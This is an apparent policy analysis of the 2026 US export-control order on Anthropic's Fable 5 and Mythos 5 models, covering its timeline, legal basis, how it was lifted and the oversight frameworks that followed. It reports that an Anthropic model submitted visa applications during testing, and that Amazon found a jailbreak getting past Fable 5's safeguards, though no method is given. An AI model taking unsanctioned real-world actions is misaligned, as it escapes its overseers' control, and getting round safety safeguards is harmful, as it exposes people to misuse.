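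Cai and Haslett (2026) give a different version in their Politico report, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Jassy does not ask the government to take the models away in either version.

Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said these companies had also found the workaround. Neither outlet named the companies or described their evidence, so the companies' calls add little to Amazon's report.

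The rest happened on Friday. Times are Eastern:

| Time on 12 June | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discuss what to do | Officials |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Amodei | A person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source |
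| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | A person close to Anthropic |
| Afternoon | Amodei joins three calls with about half a dozen senior officials | Officials |
| Before the letter | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, warns Amodei that it is coming | A US official |
| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |

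Officials said they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". On the calls, he argued that the jailbreak was narrow and less dangerous than a universal one. Officials had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to Cai and Haslett. Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

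The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, so Anthropic had somewhat longer than the ultimatum allowed. By the officials' own account, they tried to reach Amodei only after their Friday meeting, and the letter came that afternoon, so the effort at persuasion did not last the 24 hours that Politico described.

In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Amodei called Lutnick back on the night the letter arrived, having realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The letter restricted only exports and foreign nationals, but on this account officials wanted the models offline for everybody. The Next Web's phrase "shut it all down" therefore misdescribed the order's terms but may have been right about its intention. The account comes from a single anonymous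 official, but it is fairly believable because it reflects badly on the government, which would have used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans.

### Where the accounts conflict

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed. A person close to Anthropic replied that there was "never any begging", only a deadline. The company denies refusing to fix anything.

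The two sides may be talking about different refusals. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and then work with them on the flaw. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing it. He therefore declined to take the models down that afternoon, but nobody has published evidence that he refused to repair the safeguards. In Nolan's version, the government told Anthropic to either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, but the 90-minute limit left it little choice because it could not have trained and tested a new safeguard in that time.

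Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb, so his reluctance baffled them. Their surprise is understandable, although someone can think a technology is very dangerous and still consider a particular flaw trivial.

The accounts also differ on whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had announced its plans to the government several times and the government had not objected. On the night of the order, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official may have meant Friday's calls, since both models were already out.

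Neither side has produced a document that would settle this. Politico reported that the administration reviewed Fable 5 beforehand, so officials most likely examined the model and let the release go ahead. No law required their approval, and giving it would not have stopped them from acting on new information. But approval would weaken an official's complaint to Axios that Anthropic released the model knowing somebody might jailbreak it. Anthropic had said publicly at launch that its safeguards were not perfect, so officials had the same warning.

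The remaining conflict is about how much the government told Anthropic. The company's source says the 1 p.m. caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg (2026), which obtained a copy. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. Officials have said they made the seriousness of the problem clear, but they have not said they handed over anything in writing.

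Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw. By that evening, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It did not know what the government had concluded from them, or whether the NSA had found something worse than Amazon had.

Officials later insisted that they had not simply taken Amazon's word. The US official who described Lutnick's calls said the government had run its own tests. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had only about a day between Jassy's call and the letter to test the jailbreak, and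 it has not published any results, so outsiders cannot check whether its experts confirmed a serious danger in that time.

### How one company can need a licence by letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which civilian goods, software and technology need an export licence. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It usually lists an item by its technical features, and the restriction then applies to every company that makes one.

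BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a regulation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are private and often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler testified that the letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

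Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He warned of civil and criminal penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two provisions he relied on:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
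- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users, or being put to military-intelligence uses, in certain countries. These include China and Russia.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, so the licence requirement was not formally a ban. But it would have needed individual licences, and the company says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

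### A German engineer in San Francisco

Export law can apply even if nothing leaves the country. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

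Suppose Anthropic had left Fable 5 running, and a German engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa had opened it the next morning. She types a question and a server in the United States answers it. On the government's reading of the rules, the following happens:

1. The engineer is a foreign person, because she has neither citizenship nor a green card.
2. By letting her use the model, Anthropic releases it to her.
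3. The law treats that release as an export to Germany.
4. The letter requires a licence for every such export, so Anthropic has broken the law unless it already has one for her.

An American in the United States could use Fable 5 without Anthropic needing a licence, and so could a German living there with a green card. If the American flew to Berlin and opened the model there, Anthropic would need a licence because the letter also covered every destination abroad. The rules applied to Anthropic's own staff, so a German researcher without a green card could not have worked on repairing Fable 5 unless the company had a licence.

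Anthropic had no effective way to tell these people apart. A user's internet address gives a rough location, and a payment card may give a billing country, but neither shows whether someone in San Francisco has a green card. Blocking foreign addresses would have cut off the American in Berlin but not the German engineer.

Many people also use Claude through another company's software, which sends their requests to Anthropic through an API. Anthropic may then know which company sent a request but not who typed it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check every internal tool and automated agent that could pass a foreign employee's request to the models.

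If a million people in the United States used Fable 5 in a day and 5% of them were foreign nationals (both figures are invented), leaving it on for that day would have meant at least 50,000 unlicensed exports. Anthropic could have started checking passports and residence papers, but it could not have built a system for this in an evening, so it had to shut off access for everyone to be sure of serving no foreign nationals. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at vetted organisations, so sorting them by nationality might have been possible with more time, but the letter allowed no time for this.

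### Is using a hosted model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers its developer controls. Users send questions and receive answers but never get the model's weights.

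BIS had addressed a similar question in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that giving customers remote access to cloud software, without transferring technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. If Anthropic released nothing to the German engineer, there was no deemed export and the second step of the example fails.

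The Commerce Department's best answer may be that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, which makes access look more like a transfer. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude this way, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay replies with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy helps Anthropic, although a court might decide that distillation is a more practical way to copy a product than reconstructing its source code.

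Another theory applies the controls to the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. Rozenshtein suggests that this could include an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon, and the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item they help to make. The theory would more easily justify blocking hacking instructions than stopping a Canadian from using a model to draft a letter. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disputed.

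The military-intelligence rule also fits a worldwide order poorly. It concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners of any nationality, from Chinese spies to British hospital staff. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who found the move "baffling". The administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China, but was now cutting off allies that used Mythos models to find flaws in critical systems.

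Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. If he was right, Anthropic could legally have left both models on. But no company would want to risk criminal penalties to test that theory, and Lutnick had reportedly told Amodei what he expected.

Congress's actions count somewhat against the department. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. This is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that may already exist.

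Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true of the military-intelligence rule, but it does not settle the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the section on emerging technologies, which contains the process they asked about.

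On 23 June a customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's powers and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which some US sanctions laws protect. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, raised a related free-speech concern with Nolan, because courts have treated published computer code as a form of speech. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

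These objections mostly concern the order's breadth. The department could have defended a control on the weights, or a licence requirement for users in China, much more easily. But neither measure would have taken Fable 5 off the market, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers and the company already barred Chinese users.

### The alleged Chinese access to Mythos

Officials also had a concern that predated the jailbreak. On 13 June Albergotti reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. China could have used the model to attack American systems or tried to copy it by distillation.

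Later reports point to a dispute over a Project Glasswing member, not a break-in. According to a *Washington Post* story summarised by Nolan, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive Mythos Preview, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

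Other news outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom denied having any ties to China, Wired reported in *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*. The White House made a stronger accusation to Axios, describing an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. It also said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter about two weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked access without any such threat.

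The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Gizmodo noted the newspaper's disclosure that its owner is Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. The story took some attention away from Amazon's part in the affair, although that does not make it false.

If the reports are right, officials had already considered export controls when Jassy called, which would help explain how they imposed them within a day. A rule about foreign military intelligence also fits the Korean episode better than it fits a jailbreak. But the episode is a weak reason for shutting down two models on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the telecommunications company had already lost its access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not brought up Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5, and a person close to the company noted that the letter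 mentioned neither China nor SK Telecom. The government has not published evidence of the alleged ties.

### The executive order of 2 June

Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump signed the order on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

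In the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 30 days to begin strengthening government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. He gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, which would work as follows:

- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests.
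- Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Axios credited this limit to Sacks, who feared that licensing would entrench the biggest laboratories.

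The order was a week old when Anthropic released Fable 5, and agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Anthropic could not have broken the framework's rules, because they were not yet due and the scheme was voluntary. The officials' complaint makes more sense if it refers to an informal understanding. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order. If so, officials could reasonably have expected close cooperation when a problem appeared. Neither side has disclosed what, if anything, Anthropic agreed to do.

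If Anthropic's defenders accused the administration in turn of ignoring its own ban on licensing, they would probably be wrong in law. Trump ruled out using the voluntary framework as authority for licences, but he left the agencies' existing powers intact, and Commerce relied on those. In practice, the result was still close to what he had seemed to rule out. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path, which gives them little reason to treat the framework as optional.

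Officials also disagreed about what had to happen before Anthropic got its models back. Sacks said the administration would lift the controls once the company fixed the safety problem. But another official had told Axios on 12 June that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its own computers, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to meet that second condition.

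### The process Anthropic had asked for

On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had published a proposed framework for such a process two days earlier, alongside Amodei's essay. The framework also calls for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards to keep the responsible agency from having too much discretion.

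| | Anthropic's proposal | The June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New powers beyond current law | Existing export law, used in a new way |
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | One company and two of its models |
| Danger | Catastrophic harm in four named areas, including cyberattacks | Possible military-intelligence use, which Lutnick did not explain |
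| Evidence | The developer's published tests and an independent evaluator's published review | Amazon's report and the government's own tests, all unpublished |
| What the government can do | Block or deter a deployment | Require licences for use abroad or by foreign nationals |
| Penalties | Civil fines linked to global revenue, rising for repeat offences | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Protection against misuse | Procedural, judicial and structural safeguards | No written reasons or conditions for lifting the order |

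Officials used a power close to the one Anthropic wanted them to have. Amodei had said the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks, and he listed cyberattacks among those risks. Anthropic therefore could not object in principle to the government's stopping a model, and it didn't. It objected to the evidence and the procedure, where the two columns differ most. The outside test that set off the order came from Amazon, which was hardly an independent evaluator because it was both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

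Anthropic's process might still have led to a ban. The company accepted that nobody could yet rule out jailbreaks, and a cautious government could have blocked Fable 5 on that ground alone. But Anthropic would have known the government's reasons and could have challenged them, and the same rules would have applied to OpenAI and Google.

Officials can answer that Congress had passed no such law. If they were right about the jailbreak, hackers could have used Fable 5 long before Congress passed one. This is a good argument for acting quickly with whatever powers the government had, but it does not explain why Lutnick left out his reasons. He could have described the danger in a few sentences, or in a classified briefing if the details were sensitive, without delaying the order.

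## How the restrictions were lifted and what replaced them

Lutnick's letter of 12 June set no conditions for lifting the controls, so Anthropic had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy officials. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei took a "hands-off role", which reduced friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

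### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, or to their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, so they could work on the model again. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

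Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not explain what the company had fixed. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

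Export rules, read literally, already let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to any US organisation that could keep foreign nationals away from the model, whether or not the annex named that organisation. Anthropic instead said it was restoring access for "the approved set of providers", so in practice the government was using a power that covers only foreign customers to choose American ones.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter for Reuters, reported that the department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic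 fail to adhere to its commitments". The first ground is so broad that the department could do this even if Anthropic kept all its commitments.

The same day, Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

1. It would give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff would work alongside the government's testers.
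2. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share new safeguards so that the government could test them.
3. It would set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It would work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued Anthropic's work with the government on pre-release testing, which had begun nearly two years earlier. The company did not promise to wait for permission before releasing a model, but after June, releasing one over officials' objections would be a large risk.

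### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but gave it only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to the company, officials asked it to start with a limited preview after it showed them its plans and the model's capabilities.

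Little else is known about the request. OpenAI's explanation, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, mentions no official, letter or legal power. Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Semafor and Bloomberg described the partners as government-approved. If OpenAI's wording is exact, officials may have received a list without being able to veto it.

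Wingrove and Metz wrote that OpenAI acted "under pressure". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the company had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is likely, although the think tank cites no explicit threat. OpenAI complied, though Altman complained on X that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, so the request delayed the public release by about two weeks.

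### Customers, allies and investors

Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them. Glasswing's overseas members also waited longer, because the June annex listed only American organisations and Anthropic was still negotiating for the rest when the controls ended.

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days because of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed that Europe needed its own AI. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the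 most advanced models.

Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes makes everyone less prepared for a shared crisis, because it weakens the evidence about what the models can do. Fable 5 is an example. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had got further with the model's safeguards than any other outside tester, but its staff were foreign persons under the order. The order therefore restricted some of the people best placed to help officials who wanted to know how dangerous a jailbreak could be.

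The financial damage is harder to measure, because Anthropic's half-year accounts cannot show what it would have sold without the shutdown, and its May funding round closed before the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, thought the listing might suffer from the "overhanging risk" that the government could switch the models off again. The record share sale in November suggests that this risk did not deter investors.

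### The framework nobody could read

Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models by the start of August. Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Sources described its main terms in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
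- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Officials from several agencies review a model for 30 days before its release. During that time the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits employees' access and logs who uses it.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the "trusted partners" with early access would be. Officials also urged developers to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they find. Chatham House notes that reviews at this stage also do not slow the development of stronger models.

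On 9 September, 28 organisations that rarely agree, among them the Center for American Progress and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, jointly asked Trump to publish the secret framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security reasons, but warned that the framework gave officials the power to "deny or restrict access for the general public", and that rules known only to the largest companies would help those companies entrench themselves.

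They had a strong case. A government has good reason to hide the tests it uses to measure hacking ability, since developers could train for them and enemies could learn from them. It has much less reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can challenge it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Amazon, which had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, did not sign. The companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the Accord as voluntary but "morally binding",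 with room for legislation later.

The Accord contained no dates. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic in March.

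The task force soon took a stricter tone than the Accord, telling AI companies in October to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it at once. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

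A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The companies also set the minimum standards themselves. Even if they keep all their promises, the Accord only partly addresses the danger officials cited in June. One aim of the controls is to ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim concerns models acting on their own, whereas Amazon had found a way for a user to get past a model's safeguards.

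### Amodei's autumn proposals

Amodei asked for more than the Accord required. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In January he had thought a "slight moderation" was the most anyone could achieve. He now proposed three steps:

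1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development.
3. The United States would seek an agreement on AI safety with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The other two depend on governments.

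In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These controls on development were missing from Amodei's June essay, which covered only releases.

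He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with Anthropic's June paper, which asked for the option of one. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also acknowledged a problem with the company's founding bet. Anthropic has more influence over rivals' safety practices when it leads, he said, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

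Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not want him or his industry to set the pace. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and preparing to sell shares on the promise of an enormous market. His objection applies most directly to embedded evaluators, whom a company admits voluntarily and could presumably send away. It is weaker against the November plan, which asks for laws, although Amodei was still proposing how the government should regulate his company.

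Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had a point about the compulsory waits, since a rule that slows every developer tends to preserve their order, and Anthropic was near the front. But the same rule would also reduce a leader's advantage if its stronger models were speeding up its research. Amodei's plan offered nothing to people who wanted development to stop, including many of the signatories who called Anthropic unsafe that month.

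### What the law requires

By December 2026 the federal government had a good deal of influence over new models and very little binding law on their release:

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| June 12 order | Binding on Anthropic, with civil and criminal penalties, until Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June; its legality was disputed |
| Letters of 26 and 30 June | They changed, then removed, the licence requirement; the department reserved the power to restore it |
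| Anthropic's four commitments | Voluntary |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | No legal basis made public |
| Executive order of 2 June and the August framework | The order binds federal agencies; companies take part voluntarily |
| White House Accord and its deadlines | Voluntary |
| Amodei's plan for legislation | A proposal to Congress |

Anthropic's promises to cooperate are voluntary, and it faces no fine for breaking them, but the department has said it may restore the controls if the company breaks them. The Accord's deadlines are also voluntary, and there is no comparable penalty for missing them.

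### Licensing without a statute, or an interim step

The Center for American Progress argues that these measures amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, even though Trump's executive order disclaimed compulsory licensing. The think tank accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly in June. It worries most that an administration could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one political party's committee early access and refusing the other, or by holding back a company's model to help a competitor. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

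These examples are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials used the framework this way. But without published rules, outsiders would struggle to tell if they had. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a burden similar to licensing, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a company seeking an ordinary licence has.

Other observers saw the arrangement as a workable stopgap. OpenAI called its limited launch a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". Mayer Brown wrote that Commerce had used its available tools against what it saw as a serious threat, and could still adopt narrower controls. For example, BIS could identify the technical features that concerned it and publish a control that applied to every developer. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters on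 30 June that there now appeared to be a process, but he doubted that it dealt with equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

Officials lifted the restrictions quickly, which supports this view. Both companies got their models to the public within three weeks, and a statute would have taken much longer to pass. But calling a measure interim implies that something more settled will follow. The August framework was supposed to be a repeatable process, but only the companies that officials briefed could judge whether it was. The Accord is public, but it leaves the companies to check themselves and does not settle when the government may stop a release. In December the department still held the position on this that Lutnick had set out in his letter of 30 June, that it could restore the controls if circumstances changed.

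## Competing explanations of the June restriction

Within days of the 12 June order, people were explaining it in five ways. Some thought Anthropic's warnings had frightened officials, and others thought the administration was punishing a critic. Officials said they had faced a real danger and an uncooperative company. Axios' sources described two sides that could not talk to each other, and several policy writers put most of the blame on the lack of rules. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said it was either "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

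The explanations overlap, so no single fact can rule out all but one. But they create different expectations about which companies the government would restrict and when it would relent:

| If the cause was | One would expect restrictions on | One would expect them to end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warnings | Anthropic, and others only once the fear had spread | Slowly, because the model's abilities had not changed |
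| A wish to punish a critic | Anthropic alone | When Anthropic gave in politically |
| A real danger and a slow company | Any developer with a comparable model and flaw | Once the company repaired the flaw |
| Bad dealings between the two sides | Whichever company officials got on badly with | Once the talks improved |
| A lack of rules | Whichever company happened to set off an alarm | Once officials had improvised a settlement |

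### Warnings that frightened officials

Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, blamed the restriction on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". "One reaps what one sows," he wrote, according to Just Security. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but also condemned the order for politicising AI.

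The best evidence for this view is that officials judged the danger of rival models by whether they exceeded the level of Mythos, the product Anthropic had warned them about. When Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, officials already believed that those safeguards contained something very dangerous. This helps explain why they reacted so strongly to a flaw that many security experts considered minor.

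Amodei's warnings do not explain the timing of the restriction. He had been issuing them for years, and officials still let Anthropic release Fable 5 on 9 June. They acted only after hearing from Amazon. They had evidence of the model's abilities from government testers as well as from Anthropic.

A further difficulty is that two weeks after the order, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although it was quieter about safety than Anthropic, which Axios called the loudest of the frontier laboratories on the subject. But by then Anthropic's warnings could have changed how officials saw every powerful model, and the order had set a precedent. OpenAI's case therefore shows only that a company could face limits without having given such warnings itself.

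LeCun also blamed Anthropic, which requires a further argument. If Anthropic had released the same model in April without mentioning hacking, officials might have stayed calm until somebody used it in a serious attack, and then faced an emergency unprepared. Whether Anthropic was wrong to warn them depends on how dangerous the model was, which can't be established from the officials' fear.

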